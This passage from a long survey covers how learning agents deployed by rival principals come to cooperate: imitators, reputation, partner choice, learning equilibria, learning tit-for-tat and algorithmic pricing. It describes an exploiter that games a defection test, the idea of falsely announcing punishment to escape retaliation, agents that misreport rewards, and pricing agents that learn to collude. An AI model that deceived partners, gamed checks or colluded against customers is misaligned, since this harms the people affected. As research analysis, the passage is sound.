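### One selfish learner among four imitators

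Eccles and colleagues built agents called imitators, which learn to treat others as well or as badly as others treat them. An imitator trains alongside a selfish learner and receives the game's reward plus an extra term:

extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − selfish learner's niceness)².

The niceness of an action is how much it changes another agent's expected reward, much like the influence that Reciprocators measure. A neural network estimates the imitator's expected reward before and after each of the selfish learner's actions, and the imitator adds up the differences over the game. Each action loses 5% of its weight at every step, so it counts half as much after about 14 steps, which makes the imitator forgiving.

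The imitator measures its own niceness by applying the same network to its own actions, as though it were in the selfish learner's place. It therefore doesn't need the other agent's rewards, but it does need that agent's observations and actions, and the two must be in symmetrical positions. The network's estimates are unreliable for actions that the selfish learner rarely takes, so Eccles and colleagues also penalise the imitator for choosing them. A second version replaces the network with a hand-written measure, such as the number of coins stolen in Coins or the amount of waste removed in Cleanup.

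In Coins, one imitator and one selfish learner earned more in total than two selfish learners, and the players collected a larger share of their own coins. The network learned which actions do harm. Its average estimate was −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and close to zero for taking one's own coin or none. It also gave negative values to steps towards the other player's coin, which amTFT would not record as a debit. But neither version reached the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two sharply different policies, which makes it easier for a learner to learn the consequences of its actions.

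The five-player experiments used Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, as in HarvestPatch, apples stop growing back if players pick too many. Each group had one selfish learner and four imitators, so the results don't show what one or two imitators could achieve in a mostly selfish group.

In *The Imitation Game*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) report that groups made up of a selfish learner and imitators earned more total reward than groups of five selfish learners in both Harvest and Cleanup, and much more in Cleanup. Every agent in the mixed groups also did better than agents in the selfish groups. In a typical Cleanup episode, the selfish learner cleaned the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish groups stripped the apples so quickly that the average apple was picked only a tenth of the way through the episode (with evenly spaced picking, it would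 be halfway). Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, but recovered once the imitators had learned to match the selfish learner's restraint.

These groups largely avoid the attribution problem, because only one agent's behaviour needs a response and the other four respond to it. In the public good above, a defector facing four reciprocators would get 0 points instead of 2. Influence measurements in Cleanup fit this explanation. With the hand-written measure of niceness, the selfish learner's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other pairs. With the learned measure, the gap was smaller, at 0.35 compared with about 0.2. If a group had two selfish learners and only one of them contributed, the imitators would have to choose which to match. Matching the average would punish the contributor as well.

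Cooperation also depended on the imitators staying. After a selfish learner had trained with imitators, several copies of it continued learning in Cleanup without them, and their contributions fell quickly. With five principals, four would have to deploy imitators and keep them running to sustain cooperation.

### Randomised and uncertain preferences

An imitator receives a reward for reciprocating. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) looked for a way to make reciprocity emerge without such a reward. The method, developed at OpenAI, varies how much weight each agent gives to the others' rewards during training.

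At the start of each training game, the method divides the agents into random groups. It gives every agent a random weight between 0 and 1 for its own reward and for each groupmate's, then scales these weights to add up to 1. For example, an agent with 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its partner learns from 75% of its own reward and 25% of its partner's. The agents see only noisy versions of the weights, and the amount of noise differs between agents, so one may know that it is playing with a friend while the other is unsure. An unsure agent has good reason to watch how its partner behaves. In the tests after training, every agent cares only about its own reward and knows that the others do too.

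The two-agent experiments used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −2 for its partner. In a single round, an agent benefits from cooperating if its weight on the partner is at least 1/3. This is true in 3/8 of cases, because the two agents share a group in half the games and three-quarters of the agents in those games have a high enough weight. The agents therefore train with some partners who have a reason to cooperate and others who have a reason to defect. Weis and colleagues later got a similar variety of partners by adding players with simple, fixed strategies.

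In the tests, agents with ordinary selfish training always defected against each other. Baker's agents cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Changing what the agents knew about the weights during training gave very different results:

| Information during training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Noisy, and different for each agent | To cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors |
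| Exact weights | Less stable reciprocity |
| Exact weights, with nearly equal sharing inside each group | No reciprocity |
| Noisy, but identical for both agents | To defect against each other |
| Separate noise, but equal uncertainty | To cooperate, often even with a constant defector |

The third row is closest to team reward. Agents that know exactly who their teammates are, and share rewards equally with them, can decide how to act without observing other agents. This supports Baker's argument that agents that have seen only cooperation in training may behave unpredictably when they meet a defector.

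In Baker's experiments with three agents, two played each round while the third watched. When an agent first played against someone it had watched, it usually cooperated more if that player had cooperated with others. Agents with selfish training, or without uncertainty, never learned to do this. In a longer test, Baker checked whether an agent could tell a cooperative acquaintance from a defector after several rounds. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the acquaintance, but only if its training had included many games against older versions of the agents.

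Baker used a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy to study team formation. In each round, an agent either chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If a choice is not mutual, the chooser loses 2 points and the chosen agent gains 1. An agent can get 3 points by pairing with someone new while its old partner still chooses it. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole game, and greater uncertainty in training made the pairs more stable.

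Two agents can cooperate at a third's expense. In Oasis, a physics-based survival game, three agents compete for enough food to support only two. Baker's agents died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. But after training with high uncertainty, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food. A higher average reward would not help that agent's principal.

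Removing the uncertainty about the random weights made no difference in Cleanup and Harvest. The agents still earned a high total reward when they knew the weights exactly. Baker reports only total rewards for these games, so the agents may have learned to help the group whatever the others did.

### Choosing partners by their record

When agents interact in pairs, they can punish a defector by playing with somebody else, without lowering the other cooperators' payoffs. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) studied this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using selfish learners and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section. In each round, every agent could see all the others' last moves and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

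The agents learned to defect when they were paired at random. When they could choose partners, they first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Being picked still gave cooperators more games than defectors, and so more chances to earn reward. Agents then began to retaliate against exploiters, and after about 15,000 episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation, with tit-for-tat as the most common strategy.

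Rival organisations rarely publish everything their agents do. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues measured how much agents need to see to learn to cooperate. They used the same payoffs and averaged results over 20 runs with 30 agents.

| What agents learn from | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Their own games, with only the choosing agent updating its choice of partners | Under 20% |
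| Their own games, with both agents updating it | Over 40% |
| The same, plus one randomly chosen observer of each game | Over 90% |

Agents that relied on their own experience chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, and did worse when a partner changed its behaviour. With observers, they chose 4.26. Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, and the next largest group always cooperated. When the agents explored or learned faster, more of them became unconditional cooperators and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. García and Traulsen found the same weakness in their simulations, where unconditional cooperators allowed defectors to return.

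Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove a condition under which leaving defectors promotes cooperation. Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts as it learns. A pair stays together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the agent gets a random new partner. Cooperating costs c points, and a partner's cooperation is worth b. In a two-round game, learning increases cooperation on average if

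b × variance − 2c > 0,

where the variance is that of the cooperation probabilities across the population.

The variance matters because keeping a cooperative partner is only worthwhile if a random replacement would probably cooperate less. If all agents cooperate equally often, an agent gains nothing by keeping its partner. Since the variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, the formula requires b to be more than 8 times c, although Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement of 4 times. The condition is less strict in longer games. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population moves towards defection.

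In simulations with 1,000 agents, when agents left defectors, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors instead of reaching full cooperation. With b = 3, c = 0.1 and a starting variance of 0.05, these populations did not initially meet the condition, since 3 × 0.05 is less than 0.2. Random differences in the agents' experiences probably made their behaviour varied enough for cooperation to develop. Russell and colleagues show that faster learning has this effect even when all agents start identical.

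Choosing partners does not solve the five-player public goods problem, because the defector benefits from every contribution even if no other agent chooses it as a partner. Partner choice could work only if the defector could be excluded from the good.

### Reputation

Agents can also punish a defector they have never met. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent treats others according to their reputation, which depends on how they have treated third parties. Researchers usually study this with a donation game, in which a donor decides whether to pay a cost to give a recipient a larger benefit. A social norm then determines the donor's new reputation:

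| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The last column shows whether a norm distinguishes punishment from defection. An agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation under Image Score and Shunning, but not under Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

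Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested such norms on 50 selfish learners, split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. An agent that helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 10. They ran each norm 50 times, with a 1% chance of error in acting, in assigning reputations and in reading them. Stern Judging led to high cooperation and similar payoffs for the two groups. When Stern Judging applied within groups and Image Score between them, the agents could still learn to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. The designers of a reputation system therefore influence both how much agents cooperate and who benefits.

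Smit and Santos help their agents learn by crediting any donation an agent receives to that agent's last action as a donor. Without this shortcut, an agent has to work out how its action affected its reputation, and how its reputation affected later partners. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, May 2026) named this the influence attribution problem. An action can change how other agents treat each other before it affects the original agent's reward, so the number of paths from action to reward grows rapidly.

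In this version of the donation game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then publishes a signal about the donor. The learning agent fits a model of how each other agent donates and signals, using only behaviour it can observe. It links these models to calculate how a small change in its own policy would affect its later rewards.

Suppose donating one unit takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3. If donating one more unit raises an agent's reputation by 0.2, and later partners donate 0.5 units more for each unit of reputation, each partner donates 0.1 units more, which gives the agent 0.3 points. After four meetings, the agent has gained more than the 1 point it gave up. Standard learning methods have to discover the link between donating and these later gains from noisy totals. In the main experiment, agents trained with the standard methods that Lin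 and colleagues tried ended up donating almost nothing to anyone.

The agent played with one partner that always defected and another whose generosity depended on both players' reputations. It earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as when it had direct access to the others' rules. It learned whom to help and what signals to send.

This shows that a selfish agent can learn to fit into an existing reputation system. Since the other agents never learned, it doesn't show that a population of such agents would create or maintain one. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which learners with public reputations did not start cooperating until the researchers added fixed players or an extra reward. Their agent also learned to exploit partners in good standing when it played a Prisoner's Dilemma against two Stern Judging players. It chose its signals for its own benefit,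 so a system that relies on reports from rival agents would need a way to keep those reports honest.

### Group size and observation

Eccles and colleagues tested imitators only in groups of two and five, and each imitator could see all of the selfish learner's observations and actions. The hand-written measure of niceness worked faster and better than the learned one in Harvest, so imitators benefit from a clear standard of good behaviour. Imitation should be harder in larger groups with several selfish learners, because each imitator has to divide its response among them.

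Baker's method needs agents that are unsure about each other's preferences but can see each other's actions clearly. Two agents reciprocated reliably, but three needed extra variety in training to learn to track reputations. Baker did not test large groups, and warns that credit assignment becomes exponentially harder as cooperative groups grow. Credit assignment is easier in the public good above because contributions add up. When the value of an action depends on exactly what everyone else does, an agent in a group of ten with two actions each may have to learn the values of 1,024 combinations of actions.

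Partner selection depends heavily on observation, and larger groups need more of it. Leung and colleagues found that mutual cooperation fell to about 85% with 50 agents and one observer per game, and rose back above 90% with a second observer. How often agents observe each other can explain this. If agents choose partners evenly, each takes part in about two games a round, so an agent in a group of 30 observes any given agent about once every 14 rounds. In a group of 50, it does so about once every 24 rounds, or every 12 with two observers. The number of observers per game therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the group to keep agents' information equally recent.

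Group size mattered little in Lin and colleagues' reputation experiments. Against Stern Judging players, their agent earned 93–95% of the reference payoff in every group from 5 to 30. Its payoff fell more when each pair met only once, from 99% to 79% of the reference in the main experiment, and its signals no longer distinguished between good and bad behaviour. A public record can replace most of what agents would learn from meeting again, but these results come from settings where every agent can read the record and the others apply a stable norm.

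## When principals choose which algorithm to deploy

In the earlier table of three simple agents, each principal chose between fixed strategies. A principal who deploys a learning agent instead chooses a rule for how the agent will change its behaviour as it plays. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argue that this choice is a move in a game against other designers. Agents from different designers need not have anything in common, so they may not all learn by the same rule. Game theorists often assume that all players do, which they can justify for people because people are built alike.

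### Learning games and learning equilibrium

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, distinguish two games. In the base game, such as Coins, agents act and collect rewards. In the learning game, each principal submits a learning algorithm before play starts and receives its agent's long-run average reward. A learning algorithm takes the history so far and returns the policy to use next. Two algorithms σ₁ and σ₂ form a learning equilibrium if, for any other algorithms σ₁′ and σ₂′,

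V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂).

Brafman and Tennenholtz, who introduced the term, require this to hold in every game of a given class, because their agents start without knowing the payoffs.

Algorithms that reach an equilibrium of the base game can fail this test. Two naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma end up in mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of that game, but either principal would gain by switching to M-FOS, which extorts naive learners. Algorithms that do well against a given set of opponents can also fail. Reciprocators did well against every partner in Zhou and colleagues' tournament, but a principal facing one would do slightly better with M-FOS than with a second Reciprocator.

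Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that learning equilibria exist when each agent can see both players' actions and payoffs. In their construction, player 1 repeats each of its k actions k times while player 2 cycles through its own, so both know the whole payoff table after k² rounds. They then play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and each punishes the other for any departure. The number of rounds before a departure stops benefiting the player who makes it grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy.

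In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploration takes four rounds, and the agents then defect in every later round, because mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium. Neither principal can gain by switching algorithms, but each gets only 1 point a round. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also prove that a version exists that maximises the players' total payoff.

### How much a switch can gain

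Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure how far an algorithm is from equilibrium. They use the ratio of the highest payoff a principal could get by switching algorithms to the payoff from keeping the current one, assuming the partner keeps that algorithm in both cases. A ratio of 1 means the principal gains nothing by switching. For two classic algorithms, fictitious play and regret matching, no single upper limit on the ratio holds across all games.

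A small example shows why. In fictitious play, an agent chooses the best reply to the mix of actions its partner has played so far. Suppose two such agents play this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 100, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 101, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the row player, so its agent plays Bottom, the other agent learns to play Left, and each gets 2. If the row player's principal switches to an agent that always plays Top, the other agent learns to play Right and the row player gets 100, 50 times as much. Replacing 100 and 101 with larger numbers can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

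Bajaj and colleagues repair both algorithms by adding a threat. Each agent explores until it knows all the payoffs, then follows the original algorithm as long as its partner does, and punishes permanently if the partner deviates. Under mild conditions, this brings the ratio down to 1. In the example, a row player that kept playing Top would face Left forever and get 1. But Top and Right would give the row player 100 and the column player the same 2 points as before. The threat therefore prevents a change that would harm nobody, which shows that a learning equilibrium can be stable and still very inefficient.

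In *Learned Collusion* (2023), each principal uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and chooses only one number, a bias in its own learner. An equilibrium is a set of biases that no principal wants to change alone. This restriction makes the learning game much easier to analyse, but it leaves out principals who would deploy a different kind of algorithm.

### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

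*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) constructs a learning equilibrium that is cooperative by design. The method, FCL, applies to symmetric Markov games that restart repeatedly. With N players, each agent learns 2N + 1 value functions. One is for the policy that maximises the players' total payoff. The rest, two for each player, estimate what that player could gain by defecting and how far the others could hold down its payoff.

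The outcome with the highest total payoff may favour one player, so the agents take turns in each role. In one test game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets −3. FCL agents should therefore alternate, which gives each an average of 3.5.

If one player defects, the others retaliate for K rounds of the game, where

K = (payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff under retaliation), rounded up.

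In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, this is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, so one round is enough. If the lone defector got 8 instead of 4, it would take three rounds.

Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium, but only if all players see one another's actions and rewards and no two of them defect together. The agents must also tell one another when they will explore, since otherwise an experimental move looks like a defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, selfish learners eventually did worse against FCL than another FCL agent would have. Jacq and colleagues left out cleverer opponents because they expected them to be easier to cooperate with, but the success of M-FOS is a reason to doubt that.

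### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché propose learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which replaces the shared exploration schedule with a statistical test. The principals first agree on a welfare function, which scores every possible division of rewards. The experiments use the sum of the players' rewards. While playing, an L-TFT agent trains a cooperative policy on this sum and a punishing policy on the negative of its partner's reward. amTFT instead learns its policies before deployment and punishes with a selfish policy.

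The agent sees its partner's moves but not the policy behind them. At the end of each 20-step episode, it compares two models of those moves. The first assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the sum by the same method, with an unknown amount of random exploration at the start. The second is a neural network fitted to the partner's moves. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent punishes the partner for one episode.

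Suppose a cooperative learner would by now cooperate in 90% of rounds, but the partner has cooperated in only 14 of the last 20. The flexible model fits a rate of 70%, under which these moves are more likely, though the difference could be luck. To check, the agent repeatedly draws 20 moves at random from the record, allowing repeats, and compares the models on each set. In a simplified version of the test, the flexible model wins about 89% of the time. The designer sets q, the share of wins that triggers punishment, and a lower q makes the agent more suspicious. An agent with q at 0.55 or 0.75 would punish this partner, while one with q at 0.95 would not.

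L-TFT agents also announce when they are punishing, so that the partner doesn't mistake punishment for defection and retaliate, which can happen between two amTFT agents. This requires trust, because an L-TFT agent never punishes a partner that says it is punishing. A partner that made this announcement in every episode could defect without being punished.

In an earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché prove that a related method is a learning equilibrium and converges to at least a local maximum of the welfare function. The method divides time into blocks, and an agent punishes its partner for one block if the partner departed from the cooperative algorithm in the previous block. The proof assumes that agents can verify each other's algorithm, so it does not cover the statistical test. It also assumes that early events have no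 permanent effect on the game. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important shortcoming for real agents.

### Self-play, a selfish learner and an exploiter

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT, with q set to 0.95, in Coins and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, running each pairing ten times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate fully in both games.

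Against a naive selfish learner, L-TFT punished effectively but got low payoffs itself. In the earlier draft's Prisoner's Dilemma, this pairing ended in mutual defection, so the punishment did not teach the learner to cooperate, whereas amTFT had done so in Coins. One likely reason is that L-TFT punishes in the episode after the offence, and a learner that observes only the current state cannot connect the two. The threat can still influence a principal, who can see that a naive learner does badly against L-TFT and deploy a different algorithm.

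The third opponent was an exploiter that had access to the test and its q. It simulated the test on its own behaviour, defected when it predicted it would pass and cooperated otherwise. It too ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to predict punishment for any defection. However, it was short-sighted and never planned a sequence of defections.

In Coins, the test, like grim trigger, could misclassify a different but equally short path to a coin as defection. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by treating actions of nearly equal value as equal. They report in the earlier draft that getting the desired results required a fair amount of tuning, which two principals working separately might do differently.

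### Choosing how suspicious to be

A real exploiter would have to guess q. Clifton and Riché therefore let one principal choose q for an L-TFT agent, while the other chose either an L-TFT agent or an exploiter built for a particular q. The table gives average rewards over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's reward first.

| | L-TFT 0.95 | L-TFT 0.75 | L-TFT 0.55 | Exploiter 0.95 | Exploiter 0.75 | Exploiter 0.55 |
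|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.12, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 | −1.27, −1.03 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| L-TFT 0.75 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.19, −1.11 |
| L-TFT 0.55 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.03, −1.41 |

In the single reported equilibrium, both principals randomise. The row principal chooses L-TFT 0.95 with probability 0.88 and L-TFT 0.55 otherwise. The column principal chooses L-TFT 0.55 with probability 0.88 and Exploiter 0.95 otherwise. The principals get −1.23 and −1.08 respectively, so both do somewhat worse than under full cooperation and much better than under mutual defection.

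This equilibrium is uncertain because it depends on two small payoff differences, either of which could be due to chance. Against L-TFT 0.55, the row player earns 0.07 more with L-TFT 0.95 than with L-TFT 0.55, and against L-TFT 0.95, the column player earns 0.08 more with Exploiter 0.95 than with L-TFT 0.55. The standard errors are as large as 0.1 for each payoff. Exploiter 0.75 also earns within 0.001 of what the column principal's two chosen agents earn.

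The table contains its own check on the noise. When one principal picks L-TFT 0.95 and the other L-TFT 0.55, it should make no difference which of them is the row player. But the agent with 0.95 averaged −1.21 as the row player and −1.38 as the column player. Averaging the matching cells gives a different game:

| | Partner uses 0.95 | Partner uses 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.30, −1.02 |
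| Player uses 0.55 | −1.02, −1.30 | −1.24, −1.24 |

This is a small Prisoner's Dilemma. Each principal does better with the more suspicious agent, whichever agent the other principal chooses, but both would do better if they both chose the more tolerant one. With these averages, two agents at 0.55 form an equilibrium without randomising, even when the exploiters are available. This result depends partly on a gap of only about 0.06, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the reported equilibrium.

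The loss from misjudging the partner's suspicion is clearer. Exploiter 0.95 gets −0.98 against the agent it was built for, 0.13 more than L-TFT 0.95 would get. Against L-TFT 0.55 it gets −1.81, 0.61 less than L-TFT 0.55 would get. A principal can therefore discourage this exploiter by keeping q secret.

In the longer run, every pairing converged to mutual cooperation, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1 over the final ten episodes. The losses in the table therefore come mainly from the learning period, when exploration makes defection harder to detect. If the row player lost 0.23 a step for 4,000 steps and nothing after that, its average loss over 40,000 steps would be about 0.02 a step. The loss therefore matters more to principals who expect a short relationship.

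### Disagreement about what cooperation means

L-TFT assumes that the principals have agreed on a welfare function. Suppose they have not, and their agents can reach payoffs of either (7, 2) or (4, 3), with the first player's payoff listed first. An agent that maximises the sum aims for (7, 2), which totals 9 rather than 7, while one that maximises the smaller payoff aims for (4, 3). Nash's rule multiplies the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It ranks (7, 2) higher if they would get nothing without one, and ranks the two outcomes equally if they would get 1 each.

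If each principal picks the standard that favours its own side, the first player's agent maximises the sum of the payoffs and the second's maximises the smaller payoff. The second agent then plays for (4, 3), which gives it 1 point more than its share under the first agent's standard, while the first plays for (7, 2), which gives it 3 points more than its share under the second's. Two amTFT agents would each record a debit and punish the other, although both follow an impartial rule.

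Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and tested it in two games. In the simpler one, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The other is a version of Coins with cooperation coins and disagreement coins. The players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only one player can collect each disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, while a fairness standard lets the player who gains less take some disagreement coins too.

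In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the new games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they used the same welfare function, and much worse if they used different ones. In the simple game, agents only failed to coordinate, because amTFT did not treat a different choice as defection, but in the modified Coins game, amTFT agents punished partners for following a different impartial standard.

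LOLA agents had the same problem even though they had no explicit welfare function. Different training runs in the simple game settled on different outcomes, and agents from those different runs could not coordinate with each other. Two principals can therefore end up with incompatible standards that neither of them chose.

### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions. If the agent finds that its partner is following another function in the set, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes its partner only if the partner's behaviour fits none of the functions. The table gives the scores in the modified Coins game, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two standards. The fairness standard is the total minus a penalty for inequality.

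| First player accepts | Second player accepts sum only | Fairness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Fairness only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is 0.12 when the first player insists on the sum and the second insists on fairness. It rises to 0.69 if the second player accepts both standards and to 0.91 if the first does, so one flexible player is enough to avoid most of the loss.

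The same two standards score 0.92 when the players swap them, probably because each player then follows the standard that favours its partner. In the example with (7, 2) and (4, 3), the first player would expect its partner to get 3 and the second would expect its partner to get 7. Neither could take more than the other expected, so there would be no debit to punish. Self-interested principals are more likely to choose the standards that clash.

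They also have a reason not to be flexible. Suppose that punishment leaves each player with 1 point, and that two flexible agents settle on either outcome equally often. The principals then face this choice:

| | Second player is flexible | Second player insists on (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First player is flexible | 5.5, 2.5 | 4, 3 |
| First player insists on (7, 2) | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

The principals' choice of algorithm is a game of Chicken. Each principal does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, because a flexible agent cooperates with more partners but lets one that insists choose the outcome.

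They also argue that better communication cannot remove the tradeoff. If both standards are in equilibrium, the first player cannot get more than 4 from a partner that plays for (4, 3), because otherwise it would gain by departing from that equilibrium. Likewise, the second player cannot get more than 2 from a partner that plays for (7, 2). Two stubborn agents can therefore get at most (4, 2), a total of 6, even if they avoid punishing each other. Stastny and colleagues state this limit for any pairing of standards, but their argument supports it only when each player insists on the standard that favours itself.

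### Misreported rewards

Even principals who agree on a welfare function need to know each other's rewards to apply it. Suppose principals A and B agree to maximise the sum of their payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, but B reports four times its real payoffs. The reported total is then 3 + 12 = 15 for mutual cooperation and 0 + 16 = 16 when A cooperates and B defects. If A trains on the reported total, its agent learns to cooperate while B's defects.

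Neither team reward nor a conditional strategy built from the same reports protects A against this. The conditional strategy's cooperative policy now includes B's defection, so amTFT records no debit when B defects, and CCC sets its threshold at the payoff A gets while B exploits A.

A can easily detect a lie this crude, because the agreed policy gives it 0 points when mutual defection would give it 1. Smaller distortions are harder to detect. If the outcomes are (7, 2) and (4, 3), the second player can make the rule that maximises the sum select (4, 3) by reporting more than three times its real payoffs. Under the rule that maximises the smaller payoff, the first player can get (7, 2) selected by reporting a third of its real payoffs. Both outcomes may be better than mutual defection for both players, in which case neither can detect the other's lie by checking its own payoff.

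This kind of exaggeration does not affect Nash's rule, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same number leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. But the second player could still report that (7, 2) is worth only 1 to it. If the players would get nothing without an agreement, the products would be 7 and 12 instead of 14 and 12, and the rule would select (4, 3). Nash's rule is also harder to train on. An agent can maximise the sum by adding the two rewards at each step, but the product of two long-run totals cannot be written as a sum of per-step rewards.

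Clifton and Riché say that perhaps their most restrictive assumption is that agents know each other's rewards. They suggest several ways to relax it but test none of them. An agent could treat its partner's rewards as uncertain, or infer them from behaviour. Inference makes lying less attractive, since the partner would have to act as if its false rewards were real, but a patient partner might do so for a while to secure a better division later.

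Another suggestion is to design rules that give principals a reason to report honestly. Under one standard rule, a principal whose report changes the outcome pays the amount the other principal loses from the change. If the second player's report shifted the outcome from (7, 2) to (4, 3), that player would pay 3 points to gain 1, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. Somebody has to enforce the payment, however, and principals who can enforce payments may also be able to sign the kind of reward-sharing contract described earlier.

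The problem also limits what a learning equilibrium can achieve. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that an efficient learning equilibrium, as they define it, may not exist if agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues likewise find games in which, without full observation, every algorithm leaves a large gain from switching to another. The 2002 version of *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* makes an exception for games where both players always receive the same payoff. This exception covers two agents that serve one owner, since the owner cares about their total payoff, but it doesn't cover separate principals, even if they train their agents on the total.

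## Pricing algorithms and language-model agents

Competing companies already use software to set their prices, each for its own profit, so pricing software is a practical case of agents with different principals. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Language-model agents that negotiate or trade for their users face similar dilemmas.

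### A market as a social dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products. In each period, the firms simultaneously set their own prices, each choosing from 15 options. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers tend to prefer the cheaper product, but their tastes differ and some buy neither. If the firms compete only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The table gives each firm's profit at these two prices, calculated from the model's demand formula and multiplied by 100.

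| | Partner charges 1.93 | Partner charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Player charges 1.93 | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Player charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection.

Each firm's agent used Q-learning with its own profit as the reward and observed only the two prices from the previous period. The agents chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. Training ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 400,000 to several million periods.

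Calvano and colleagues measure the agents' profits on a scale where 0% is the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of learning settings, the agents reached 70–90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, two firms averaged 85%, three averaged 64% and four averaged 56%.

Selfish learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting. One possible reason for the different result here is that the temptation to defect is weaker. Undercutting adds only 3.1 to a profit of 33.7, and mutual undercutting costs each firm 11.4. Another is that the agents can raise their prices in small steps instead of choosing between two extremes.

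Two control experiments suggest that memory and patience matter. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain dropped to 16%. For agents that couldn't remember the last prices, it was only slightly above the 12% that can arise just because the exact equilibrium price is not one of the 15 options.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove that the agents reciprocate. To test whether they do, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period, to the most profitable level for that period, and then let both agents follow their learned policies.

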